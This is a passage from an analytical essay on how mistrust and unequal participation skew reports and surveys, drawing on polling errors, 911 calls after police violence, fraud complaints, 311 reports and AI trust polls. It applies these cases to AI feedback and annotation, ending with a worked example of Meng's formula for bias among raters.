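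Election polls, unlike most surveys, can be checked against how the whole electorate voted. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found that national polls in the last two weeks of the 2020 US presidential campaign overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump by an average of 3.9 percentage points. The main cause was not that the polls had the wrong mix of ages, races or education levels. It was also not that Trump voters hid their choice from interviewers, since the error was larger in Senate and governors' races, where Trump was not a candidate.

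Clinton and colleagues conclude that nonresponse caused at least some of the polling error. Trump's most committed supporters may have avoided polls, which he had told them were fake. For example, if 94% of Republicans planned to vote for Trump but only 90% of those who answered polls did, a poll with the right share of Republicans would still understate his support.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it without knowing how nonrespondents voted. Daniel Merkle, then president of the pollsters' association that set up the task force, suggested more broadly that conservatives may be answering fewer polls because social trust has declined (Social Science Space, *Survey Experts Still Scratching Heads Over Trump-Biden Polling Fails*, 2021).

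If so, the people missing from polls because of mistrust are largely different from the people medical researchers worry about. As in Ruth's case, an AI developer could match annotators to the population by age, race and education and still miss both groups.

### Mistrust before the invitation

Equal consent rates and Alsan and Wanamaker's finding that older Black men near Tuskegee saw doctors less after 1972 could both be true, because consent rates count only people who are asked. Suppose 100 people in each of two towns have the same disease. In the first town, 80 see a doctor, who invites 40 of them to join a trial, and 20 agree. In the second, only 40 see a doctor because of mistrust. The doctor invites 20 of them, and 10 agree. The consent rate is 50% in both towns, but the second supplies half as many participants.

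Other motives may also outweigh mistrust once someone is invited. Wendler and colleagues suggest that some patients may join trials to get care they could not otherwise obtain. This would help explain why Black respondents to the Tuskegee Legacy Project were more afraid of taking part in research than white respondents but just as willing to do it. People who rate AI answers get no medical care in return, though they may need the money.

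In medicine, the participation gap probably comes more from unequal access than from refusals, because so many patients are never asked to take part. Mistrust may contribute to the access problem, but how much is far less certain, since consent records leave out people who avoided the clinic.

On online annotation platforms, as in AmeriSpeak, people first register and then choose among invitations. A developer might therefore find that mistrustful annotators accept tasks about as often as other annotators, even if mistrust had stopped many people like Ruth from registering. To detect that loss, the developer would have to invite a random sample of the public and record who refuses to sign up.

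## Emergency calls and consumer complaints: separating harm from reporting

Consent rates have a known denominator, because researchers can count the people they invited. Nobody invites people to report a burglary or a fraud, so the police and consumer agencies have no list of those who kept quiet. They see only the reports, and the number of reports depends on two things at once:

reports = number of harms × share of harms that people report

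Suppose a fraud has 1,000 victims in one district, 5% of whom complain, and 250 in another, 20% of whom complain. The consumer agency receives 50 complaints from each district and may conclude that the problem is equally large in both, although the first has four times as many victims. Such errors are easy to make because much harm goes unreported. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, the police heard about only 40% of violent victimisations in 2020.

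An analyst can separate harm from reporting by using a count of harm that does not depend on anyone's decision to report it. Dividing the number of reports by that count gives the report-to-incidence ratio. Without such a count, researchers have to estimate how many reports there should have been, and a dispute over emergency calls in Milwaukee shows that their conclusions can depend heavily on that estimate.

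### Emergency calls in Milwaukee

In October 2004, off-duty police officers at a party in Milwaukee accused Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, of stealing a badge and beat him so badly that he needed emergency care. The public learned of the beating on 6 February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* ran the story on its front page with a photograph of his swollen face.

In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) asked whether the story made residents less willing to call 911, the US emergency number. They studied calls because opinions can be a poor guide to behaviour. In a survey they cite, 93% of Black respondents and 90% of white respondents said they would call the police after a burglary. But only 35% of Black respondents expected the police to take them seriously, compared with 60% of white respondents.

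Desmond and colleagues counted crime-related calls each week in 596 small areas of about 1,000 people each, from March 2004 to December 2005. Using an interrupted time series, they extended the trend from the weeks before the story past 6 February to estimate how many calls residents would have made without the news. They then fitted a curve to the calls in the weeks after the story and added up the gap between the curve and the extended trend. Their model also allowed for the time of year, lasting differences between neighbourhoods and the number of crimes the police recorded each week.

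In the year after the story, residents made about 110,000 crime-related calls, about 22,200 below the extended trend. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56% of the loss, and calls there stayed below the trend for more than a year. Calls about car accidents rose over the same period, so residents had not stopped using 911 in general. Desmond and colleagues also looked at calls in Milwaukee after three other cases of police violence. Calls fell after news of a second local beating and after a fatal police shooting in New York, but rose after a fatal police shooting in Oakland.

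Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, found that the main result depended on an extreme outlier in the final week of data, 47 weeks after the story. An extreme value at the end of a series can bend the whole fitted curve and change the estimated gap in every earlier week. When Zoorob removed that week and changed nothing else, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Zoorob also used methods that concentrate on the weeks around the story and found no decline in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole. A plain graph of the weekly calls showed no drop.

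In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020), Desmond and colleagues dropped the outlier. They argued that the flat line on Zoorob's graph was itself a sign of reduced reporting, because crime rises as the weather warms, and recorded crime rose that spring while calls did not. After adding weekly temperature to the model, they again found a significant decline in calls, but calls returned to the expected level within a few months.

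They describe the new results as highly consistent with the old ones, but this overstates the agreement. A dip of a few months is unlikely to add up to close to 22,200 calls, so that figure is no longer safe to cite. Their point about the spring is reasonable, but it makes the result depend entirely on how many calls should have been expected as the weather warmed. Recorded crime can't settle this, since the police learn of many crimes only when someone calls. Homicides are a better check because they rarely stay hidden. Milwaukee had 87 between March and August 2005, 32% more than in the same months of other years. That would fit a rise in crime that residents did not report, but the number of homicides in one city also varies by chance.

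### Comparing calls with gunshots

Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2024), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, used gunshots detected by microphones as a measure of harm separate from 911 calls. About 100 US cities have these microphones on buildings, and they locate gunfire from small differences in when the sound reaches each one. Ang and colleagues obtained the gunshot records and 911 data from 13 cities for 2020. They kept only neighbourhoods where the microphones had detected shots, which left 12.1 million police calls and 55,523 shots. They compared the number of calls per shot before and after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd that May.

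In the weeks after George Floyd's murder, calls fell by nearly 25% and detected shots more than doubled, so the ratio of calls to shots fell by over 50%. It stayed low for the rest of the year. An earlier draft covering eight cities, quoted in the blog post *Police violence reduces civilian cooperation and engagement with law enforcement*, found little evidence that the conviction of Floyd's murderer reversed the change.

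The microphones detect more than 80% of gunshots, but they also register fireworks and backfiring cars as gunfire, and people set off a lot of fireworks that summer. Ang and colleagues therefore tried other ways of counting both calls and harm. The table shows each fall relative to the ratio's average.

| Calls counted | Measure of harm | Fall after the murder |
|---|---|---|
| All police calls | Detected gunshots | Over 50% |
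| All police calls | Gun deaths and injuries | About 75% |
| All police calls | Detected gunshots and automatic alarms | About 31% |
| Calls from the public only | Detected gunshots | Over 50% |
| Calls reporting gunfire | Detected gunshots | 22% |

Response times barely changed after the protests in the three cities that recorded them. This counts against another possible explanation, that the police did less work and calling them became pointless. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023), who studied less publicised police shootings in Minneapolis, also found no sign that officers had become less active nearby. According to Ang and colleagues, gunfire near those shootings rose by 3% to 6% while the number of calls stayed the same.

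### Whether calls per shot measure trust

Ang and colleagues' data show an average of about 152 police calls for each detected shot, and only about one of those calls reported gunfire. A surge in shootings therefore lowers the ratio of calls to shots whether or not anyone has lost trust in the police. If residents had made the same number of calls as before, twice as many shots would have cut the ratio in half.

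Ang and colleagues reply that total calls fell even though there was more gunfire to report. This is a fair point, although other kinds of crime may have become less common. Gunfire calls per shot are a closer measure of how often residents report a given crime, and they fell by only 22%. Ang and colleagues prefer to count all calls because people might stop reporting lesser crimes but keep reporting gunfire. But even the 22% drop could partly reflect habit, since neighbours who hear shots every night may stop phoning about them without thinking any worse of the police. Calls about gunfire also rose for the first four weeks after the murder before falling.

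To show that the ratio reflects trust, Ang and colleagues compared it with opinion polls from early 2020. Cities where more people viewed the police unfavourably had fewer calls per shot, while calls per resident showed no such pattern. But the comparison covers only 11 cities, and differences in gun violence could explain the pattern. More shootings automatically lower the ratio, and they may also lower people's opinion of a police force that fails to stop them.

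The National Crime Victimization Survey offers better evidence on motives because its interviewers ask victims whether they told the police and, if not, why. Ang and colleagues examined 8,287 incidents from 2020. After Floyd's murder, the share that victims left unreported mainly for reasons that Ang and colleagues class as police mistrust rose by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. The share left unreported because the matter was private or minor did not change significantly.

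This supports the idea that mistrust reduced reporting, but the change is small and only just statistically significant. The category is also broad. It includes victims who thought the police would harass them, which is institutional mistrust in the sense used here. It also includes victims who thought the police would arrive late or would not want to be bothered, and who may have expected poor service but not harm.

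These results also offer little evidence that mistrust changed whose reports the police received. Favourable opinions of the police fell among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents, and calls per shot fell by similar amounts in mostly white, mostly Black and mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods. If all groups withdraw equally, the police receive fewer reports, but from the same mix of people.

### Victims and complainants in nine fraud cases

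Devesh Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, could compare groups because he had lists of victims. For *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018), he took these lists from nine legal cases in which investigators had obtained the company's customer records. He matched them to complaints about the same companies in Consumer Sentinel, a database of complaints to government agencies and to the Better Business Bureaus, private organisations that handle disputes with businesses.

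One of the companies, Ideal Financial, bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged them $30 to $40 for nothing. It had about 2 million victims, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 complained. In the MoneyNow case, which involved a worthless business opportunity, victims lost about $2,800 each, and 144 in 1,000 complained.

The records gave victims' addresses but not their race, so Raval compared postcodes. His model estimates separately how an area's characteristics affect its number of victims and its number of complaints. The difference between the two effects shows what happens to complaints per victim:

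new ratio / old ratio = exp[(β for complaints − β for victims) × change in the characteristic]

If victims and complaints are higher by the same proportion in areas with a larger Black share, the two coefficients are equal and the number of complaints per victim doesn't change. Raval found that complaints per victim fell by 61% as an area's Black share went from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same change in Hispanic share. These estimates adjust for differences in income, education, age, unemployment, household size and urban location. If an area with no Black residents had 10 complaints per 1,000 victims, an otherwise similar area with only Black residents would have about 4.

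The estimated effect of a higher Black share was negative in all nine cases, although in one it was small and could have been due to chance. The estimated effect of a higher Hispanic share was negative in seven. The frauds ranged from spyware to herbal supplements, so the pattern probably does not come from a quirk of one company's customers.

The exact size of the gap is less certain. The 61% comes from the October 2018 version. *New report* (2018), published that month by the consumer advocacy group Consumer Action, quotes smaller gaps from the study, 44% for heavily Black areas and 36% for heavily Hispanic ones. These figures may come from a less extreme comparison than 0% with 100%. The abstract of the 2020 published version, also titled *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, reports "much lower" complaint rates but gives no percentage.

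The study can't show that Black victims complained less, because it compares areas, not individuals. It also leaves out companies with fewer than 150 complaints, so it might miss a fraud that mainly hit people who never complain. If so, the true gap could be wider.

### How raw complaint counts mislead

Ideal Financial had 162% more victims per person in majority-Black areas than the national average, but those areas sent only 82% more complaints per person. An official who saw only the complaints would correctly conclude that majority-Black areas had suffered more, but would underestimate the difference by about half.

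Raval used the nine cases to correct for this in the whole database. A complaint counts twice if it comes from an area where victims complain half as often as in a typical area. Complaints from the typical majority-Black area get a weight of about 2. In 2015, areas where almost everyone was Black sent 30% to 40% more fraud complaints per person than areas with no Black residents. After weighting, they had about 3.5 times as much fraud. Almost entirely Hispanic areas sent about half as many complaints as areas with no Hispanic residents, but had roughly 10% more fraud after weighting.

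Separating harm from reporting resolves an apparent contradiction in the FTC's statements. In 2016, the FTC said that Black and Hispanic communities appeared to underreport fraud. *Serving Communities of Color* (FTC, 2021) reported that predominantly Black communities filed reports at a higher rate than predominantly white or Latino ones. Both can be true because a community can file more reports relative to its population and still report less of the fraud it experiences.

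The weights assume that people complain about other frauds much as they did in these nine cases. However, Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, found that across 7.1 million complaints from 2014 to 2018, heavily Black areas complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at particularly high rates. This was only partly because they complained more about financial problems. People in those areas may be more willing to complain to that agency than to others, so a single weight for every agency could overcorrect. Weighting also can't reveal a type of fraud that no one reported.

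### Ignorance, distrust or alienation

A victim of fraud has to notice it, find out where to complain and decide that complaining is worth the time. People in minority areas might stop at any of these steps. To test whether they lacked information, Raval compared frauds that cost victims less than about $110 with frauds that cost them thousands. Someone who has lost thousands of dollars almost certainly knows it and has good reason to find out where to complain. If a lack of information caused the gap in complaints, the gap should be smaller for the larger losses.

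As an area's Black share rose from 0% to 100%, complaints per victim fell by 52% in the small frauds and by 80% in the large ones. For Hispanic areas, the drop was smaller in the large frauds (47%) than in the small ones (76%), so ignorance may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

Raval then considered distrust of government. In the General Social Survey, 26% of Black respondents and 24% of white respondents said that most government administrators could be trusted to do what is best for the country. The difference in general trust was much larger, with 16% of Black respondents and 39% of white respondents saying that most people can be trusted. Complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus also showed a large gap, which distrust of government alone should not produce.

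He concludes that alienation is the more likely explanation. Alienated people feel excluded from society and its institutions, and expect complaining to do nothing for people like them. Alienation differs from institutional mistrust because alienated people need not think the FTC would harm them.

Raval sets distrust of government aside too quickly, since it might explain some of the gap in complaints from Black areas. In the seven cases where he could separate government complaints from private ones, government complaints per victim fell by 82% as the Black share of an area's population rose from 0% to 100%, while complaints to the private bureaus fell by 51%. Raval points out that the mix of government and private complaints varied greatly between cases, which could distort this comparison. In the Ideal Financial case, where the mix was balanced, the falls were 70% for government complaints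 and 63% for private ones. In Hispanic areas, the gap was larger at the private bureaus, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of government were the cause.

The evidence for alienation is mostly indirect, since nobody asked these victims how they felt. The gap was about as wide in areas with a median household income of $100,000 (66%) as in those at $30,000 (61%). It should be wider in poor areas if alienation is strongest there, as the sociologists Raval cites suggest, so Raval infers that any alienation can't be due to poverty alone.

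Fear of immigration enforcement did not seem to explain the Hispanic gap either. In areas where 10% of residents were born abroad, complaints per victim fell by 57% as the Hispanic share rose from 0% to 100%, but in areas where half were born abroad, complaints per victim rose by 52%. These estimates are imprecise. Fear may matter more when the report goes to the police. Ang and colleagues cite a Dallas study that found Hispanic communities reported more crime after immigration enforcement began prioritizing violent offenders.

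Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Raval suggests that advertising might raise complaints overall without closing the gap, and that agencies should work with local organisations to persuade residents that their complaints are useful. An agency can also make complaining easier, as the FTC did when it redesigned its website, but this would help less if victims think nobody will act.

### When someone else files the report

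Hospitals depend on staff to report medication errors, falls and other safety problems. The review *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* says voluntary reporting catches only 2% to 8% of such events. A trigger tool searches patients' records for signs of harm, such as an order for a drug that reverses an overdose. A hospital could check what share of the events found by the tool staff had also reported for patients of each race, and see whose injuries staff were less likely to report.

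Counts of staff reports alone are harder to interpret. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* cites research in which staff were significantly more likely to report harm and near misses for white patients than for Black patients. In one hospital's obstetrics and gynaecology department, *Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* found fewer staff reports than expected about Asian patients and about patients who declined to state their race. But the researchers calculated the expected number from the hospital's usual mix of patients, not from a separate count of injuries, so the shortfall could mean that staff overlooked harm to Asian patients or that these patients suffered less harm.

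Because staff file these reports, a gap may reflect whose pain nurses notice or believe rather than whether patients trust the hospital. A similar gap could appear among AI incidents that reach a database through the news, since journalists decide which victims to write about.

### Measuring reporting without counting harm

Microphones, customer lists and medical records are expensive or hard to obtain. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to estimate from reports alone how quickly people report a problem. The study looked at 311 systems, which US residents use to tell their city about fallen trees, potholes and other non-emergency problems.

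Their method uses duplicates. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the problem exists, and later reports of the same tree show how often people in that area report a problem once it is there. The researchers start counting just after the first report and stop when the city inspects the tree or after a fixed period. In the simplest version, the reporting rate is:

rate = number of later reports / total time observed after the first reports

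For example, suppose a city tracks ten trees in each of two neighbourhoods for ten days after each tree is first reported, which gives 100 tree-days per neighbourhood. If residents of the first neighbourhood send 20 more reports, the rate is 0.2 reports per tree per day. If reports arrive at a steady average rate, the expected wait for a first report is 1 divided by that rate, or 5 days. If residents of the second neighbourhood send 7 more reports, the expected wait is about 14 days. The method excludes first reports from the count because every tree in the data has one, so including them would make slow neighbourhoods look faster than they are.

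Liu and colleagues proved that if a city discards duplicate reports of the same problem, it can't distinguish a neighbourhood with few problems from one that seldom reports them. They used duplicates to estimate how quickly people reported problems with street trees in New York and with roads and water services in Chicago. In New York, they excluded repeat reports by the same person. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as how dangerous the problem was. In New York, areas with higher incomes, more graduates, more white residents and denser populations reported faster. The researchers checked their method using storms, when they knew roughly when the trees had come down.

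These delays can deprive a neighbourhood of services if the city deals with problems in the order it hears about them, but they don't show that slower neighbourhoods mistrust the city. Downtown Manhattan reported about three times as fast as Queens, but far more people walk past a given tree in Manhattan, including visitors, whose reports also count. The method assumes that people report at a steady rate. If residents of some areas are more likely to assume that somebody else has already called, the method will overstate how long those areas took to make the first report.

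### Reporting harm from AI

A report about an AI system probably has more in common with a fraud complaint than with a 911 call. The person harmed often gains little by reporting and may not know that an AI system was involved. When the state agency stopped Ruth's benefits, she might have blamed a clerk. She would then have said nothing about the software because she didn't know about it, and a campaign to build trust would not have changed that. But Raval's large-loss cases suggest that gaps between communities can remain even when victims know they have been cheated. This makes his study the closest evidence here for AI incident reports, although it can't establish how much of the gap is due to mistrust.

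Applying the report-to-incidence ratio to AI would require a count of harm that does not depend on users' reports. A chatbot developer could search a random sample of conversations for dangerous advice, much as hospitals use trigger tools to search medical records, and compare the results with users' complaints. This would miss harm that happened after the user closed the chat, and harm to people like Ruth, who never used the system that made a decision about her. To count harm to them, the agency would have to check a random sample of its decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

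## Surveys and interviews: who says they would give data and feedback to AI developers

Pollsters now ask Americans whether they trust AI and the companies that make it, and the groups with the longest history of mistreatment are not always the most wary.

### Trust in AI by group

In February, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). 8% said "a great deal" or "quite a bit", 25% said "some", and 59% said "not too much" or "none".

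Pew published these answers by party but not by race. The closest comparison between racial groups comes from a question about whether AI will affect society positively, negatively or both equally over the next 20 years.

| Group | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect | Not sure | Use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 15% | 12% | 46% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 18% | 49% |
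| Black | 35% | 15% | 18% | 49% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 24% | 30% | 8% | 70% |
| Women | 43% | 11% | 15% | 47% |
| Men | 36% | 22% | 12% | 50% |
| Lower income | 40% | 14% | 19% | 41% |
| Upper income | 33% | 23% | 8% | 66% |
| Aged 18–29 | 48% | 14% | 8% | 66% |
| Aged 65 and over | 35% | 15% | 21% | 23% |

Black adults were 8 percentage points less likely than white adults to expect AI to have a negative effect. They were more often unsure, but no more optimistic. The margin of error for the 505 Black respondents is nearly 5 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. Asian adults were the most optimistic, and *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that this remained true after accounting for gender, age, income and education.

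The pattern dates back to at least 2023, when 71% of Asian adults and 67% of Black adults thought AI did at least as much good as harm, compared with 60% of Hispanic and 59% of white adults (Bentley-Gallup, *Research Shows That Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*).

Black adults also use chatbots about as much as white adults do. In the Pew survey, 15% of Black adults and 7% of white adults used them for emotional support or advice, which usually means typing in something private. These results are evidence against the simple view that mistreated groups avoid AI, but they don't show that Black adults trust AI companies, since people can find a product useful and still distrust its maker.

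Trust also varies with where people live, their income and their education. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that more Americans distrusted AI companies than trusted them, and that 48% of rural Americans did not trust AI at all, about double the share among urban Americans. Rutgers' *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S.* found that in late 2024, people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to trust AI. People on low incomes also have the most use for an annotator's pay, so some may take part despite their mistrust.

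Democrats have quickly come to trust AI and its developers less than Republicans do. In the Pew survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in AI companies, but the parties hardly differed in 2024. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in summer 2026, while the Republican share rose from 45% to 56%. Axios (2026) found that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

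Past mistreatment can't explain a reversal in under two years. Axios notes that the White House changed hands in that time, so some people may be judging AI companies by the politicians linked to them. A developer who balanced annotators by party in 2024 could find a different group reluctant to take part in 2026.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), however, found that the share of Republicans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%. Yet younger adults are among the heaviest users of chatbots, so a low opinion of AI and the businesses that use it doesn't stop people from using chatbots.

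In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses earlier Ipsos surveys, reports that optimism about AI products has grown unevenly across countries. Excitement about products only roughly indicates whether someone would trust a foreign company with their data.

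All these figures leave out people who avoid surveys. For the Pew panel, 12% of those invited answered the recruitment survey, 74% of these agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active in February, and 87% of the active members whom Pew sampled responded, for an overall response rate of 3%. Rutgers used an online sample that wasn't randomly drawn. Both adjusted their results to match the US population on traits such as age, race and education, but, as with the 2020 election polls, this can't correct for mistrust that those traits don't predict. Mistrust may therefore be higher than these polls measured.

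### Willingness to hand over data

Few polls ask whether people would give data to an AI developer. Pew came closest when it asked 2,502 adults who don't use chatbots why they don't. Concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason for 54%, behind lack of interest (60%) but ahead of doubts about accuracy (45%) and not knowing how to use them (29%). People who never use a chatbot can't rate or correct its answers, so mistrust may be preventing a lot of feedback. But respondents could give several reasons, and some who worry about privacy would have no interest in chatbots anyway.

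Al-Haque, Thompson and colleagues asked about data sharing in more detail in *An Investigation into Black and Brown Communities' Engagement with Data & Technology*. They surveyed 60 people, most of them Black and the others mainly Latin American or South Asian. About half completed the survey on tablets at a community event, and the rest came through the contacts of a local organisation that works on data equity.

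Without explicit consent, 46 of the 60 were uncomfortable with researchers using their data and 51 were uncomfortable with for-profit companies doing so. With consent, 36 were comfortable with or indifferent to research use, but 31 were still uncomfortable with company use. Asking permission therefore seems to reassure many people, though not all. When asked what would make them more comfortable, 51 chose transparency about how the data would be collected and used, and 45 chose trust in the organisation.

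Al-Haque and colleagues suggest that people in these communities would rather give their data to researchers than to companies. Their respondents did prefer researchers, but the survey had no white comparison group, so white people might prefer them just as strongly. The respondents had also agreed to answer a university survey, which probably biases the result towards researchers. And they may have pictured a company harvesting their social media posts, which is different from a company paying them to compare two chatbot answers.

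The other small survey is a pilot from Hunter College in New York. *Beyond the blank slate* (Guillemet and Korpan, 2025) reports its results from 58 Black women recruited through community and personal networks. The women were much more positive about the technology than about the people behind it. While 94% were impressed by what AI could do and 73% wanted to use it in their jobs, only 6% believed that organisations use AI ethically, and 45% thought AI's creators did not care about their community's well-being. The question about creators comes closer to measuring institutional mistrust than most poll questions do, because it concerns motives.

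Among 58 women, those who reported harm from institutions, especially the police and organisations that collect data, were more likely to mistrust AI. Guillemet and Korpan call institutional mistrust the primary driver of scepticism, but a correlation in such a small sample can't establish that. Women who are generally pessimistic might report both more past harm and less trust. The article also doesn't report whether the women would share data or rate a model's answers.

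Samples this small can show that a view exists and what reasons people give for it, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Even if Al-Haque and colleagues had drawn their 60 respondents at random, 31 objections would be compatible with anywhere from about 39% to 64% of the population objecting. Recruiting through personal contacts adds an error that no formula can estimate, because friends and neighbours tend to share opinions.

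### Black users of voice assistants and writing tools

Interviews show in more detail how bad experiences with AI affect people. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 13 Black Americans who already used writing tools such as autocorrect, Grammarly and ChatGPT. Each participant spent three minutes writing a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend. The interviewer then asked ChatGPT to continue the story in the same voice.

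Participants complained that autocorrect rewrote their slang and that ChatGPT's imitation of African American Vernacular English sounded wrong. One compared the imitation to dialogue from 1970s films. Another said autocorrect "wasn't built for us". Many still valued the tools for making their writing sound more professional.

One participant said she avoided AI for anything to do with her race and wouldn't use ChatGPT to plan a lesson on Black history. If many people are this selective, a developer could have plenty of Black users and still get little feedback from them on the subjects where their knowledge matters most. The interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers recruited only existing users, so they would have missed anyone who had stopped using the tools altogether.

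Studies of voice assistants differ on whom users blame for errors. Al-Haque and colleagues describe one in which Black participants blamed the system and felt that its makers hadn't designed it for them. In another, Black participants were more likely than white participants to blame themselves. People who think their own speech caused an error won't see a fault in the system to report.

### The disengagement loop

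*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such experiences can become self-reinforcing. A speech system misunderstands a group of speakers, who come to mistrust it and use it less. The developer then receives fewer corrections and recordings from them, so the system serves them even worse and their mistrust deepens.

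Researchers have measured the first step, unequal error rates, well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found large gaps in error rates between Black and white speakers across five major speech-recognition systems. The evidence for the next two steps, mistrust and disengagement, comes mostly from interviews in which people describe frustration, doubts about privacy and ways of working around voice tools. Black and white adults use chatbots at similar rates, which is evidence against a large overall withdrawal from AI by Black adults, although typing to a chatbot avoids the problem of a misheard accent.

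Cunningham and colleagues do not measure whether disengagement reduces corrections or whether fewer corrections make the system worse. They propose that auditors record how often people abandon a system, opt out or correct it, and also conduct interviews and ask people about trust.

The step from bad service to fewer corrections is less certain than it sounds, because people who keep using a bad system have more to correct. One of the participants in *Should AI Mimic People?* said she had to go back and restore slang that autocorrect had changed. The number of corrections a developer receives is:

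corrections = users × requests per user × error rate × share of errors that users correct

Suppose two dialects each have 1,000 speakers who make 100 requests, and users correct half of all errors. If the error rate is 10% for the first dialect and 20% for the second, the developer gets 5,000 corrections from the first and 10,000 from the second. The two totals would be equal if half of the second group left, or if they all stayed but corrected errors half as often. Whether poor service reduces feedback depends on how many people leave and how many stop making corrections. Developers could measure this from their usage logs if they knew which dialect each user spoke, but a mistrustful user might not want to tell them.

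### Organised refusal

Communities sometimes decide together to withhold data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted speech-recognition software to help transcribe its archive. In 2018 it ran a recording competition, and about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language, within ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own software and refused to give them to outside technology companies. It licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori.

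New Zealand schools once punished Māori children for speaking their language, and Te Hiku's leaders object to foreign companies now selling the language back to those children's descendants. This institutional mistrust has a clear history, yet thousands of people took part when an organisation they knew asked them. Besides trust, the competition and a wish to keep the language alive probably also motivated them.

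Te Hiku's decision kept all 2,500 speakers' recordings from outside companies, though some speakers might have been happy to sell theirs to a technology company. The case therefore can't show how many Māori speakers would have refused individually. Other groups have objected to bias bounties, which are contests that reward outsiders for finding unfair behaviour in AI systems.

A community can't protect material that is already public by refusing to share data. In 2023 Te Hiku criticised OpenAI for training Whisper, its speech-recognition model, partly on Māori speech collected from the web. A community can more easily withhold new recordings and judgments, including its judgment of how well a model speaks its language.

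Cunningham and colleagues argue that a good speech system should sometimes not listen, for example where cultural rules restrict who may record certain speech. A developer who treats the resulting gaps in its data as a recruitment problem would be trying to overcome a decision the community is entitled to make.

### From stated trust to taking part

None of these surveys and interviews tracked whether people who mistrusted AI companies later declined to rate answers, test a model or report a fault. They might not have, since the age groups that were most pessimistic in the Pew survey were also among the most likely to use chatbots.

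*Bias in the Loop* surveyed crowd-workers' attitudes to AI a week before inviting them to an annotation task, a suitable design for testing the link between mistrust and participation. But crowd-workers have already agreed to do online tasks for companies. A pollster with a random sample of the public could run a stronger test by asking panel members how much they trust AI companies and, some weeks later, inviting all of them to rate chatbot answers for a named developer. A test on Pew's panel would still miss most of the people who refuse surveys, but it would show whether the 59% with little or no confidence in AI companies accept less often than everyone else.

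## Theory: how unequal participation changes averages and reward models

Even if people who mistrust AI companies rate answers less often than everyone else, the ratings might still be accurate. The size of the error depends on how much the missing people disagree with those who take part, and a small imbalance can change which answer wins.

### A vote between two answers

Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot, and the developer wants to know which of two answers about stopped benefits they prefer. Answer X advises the user to appeal in writing and find a legal-aid lawyer, and answer Y suggests phoning the agency. Group A, 80% of users, have never claimed benefits, and 45% of them prefer X. Group B, the other 20%, have claimed benefits, and 80% of them prefer X. These numbers are invented. If everyone voted, X would win:

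0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 80% = 52%

But only 10% of group A and 4% of group B agree to rate answers. Group A supplies 8,000 raters, of whom 3,600 choose X, and group B supplies 800, of whom 640 choose X. X gets 4,240 of the 8,800 votes, or 48.2%, and loses.

More raters would not correct the error. If the chatbot had 100 million users who took part at the same rates, X would still get 48.2%, and the developer would be even more confident in the wrong result. With 8,800 raters, the usual margin of error is already only about 1 percentage point.

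### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this error:

participants' average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of people who take part, and σ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, a measure of how much people differ. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the answer (1 for X, 0 for Y).

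The formula needs no assumptions about why people take part. If *R* is 1 for participants and 0 for others, and *G* is each person's answer, the participants' average is the population mean of *R* × *G* divided by *f*. Subtracting the population mean of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. The covariance equals the correlation of *R* and *G* times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing this product by *f* gives the formula.

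In the example, *f* is 8.8%, so √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 3.22, and σ is 0.50. The error is −3.8 percentage points, so ρ is −0.038 / (3.22 × 0.50), or about −0.024. This correlation changes the winner, even though it is so small that most researchers would dismiss it.

Meng also calculates how large a random sample would be equally accurate if everyone in it answered:

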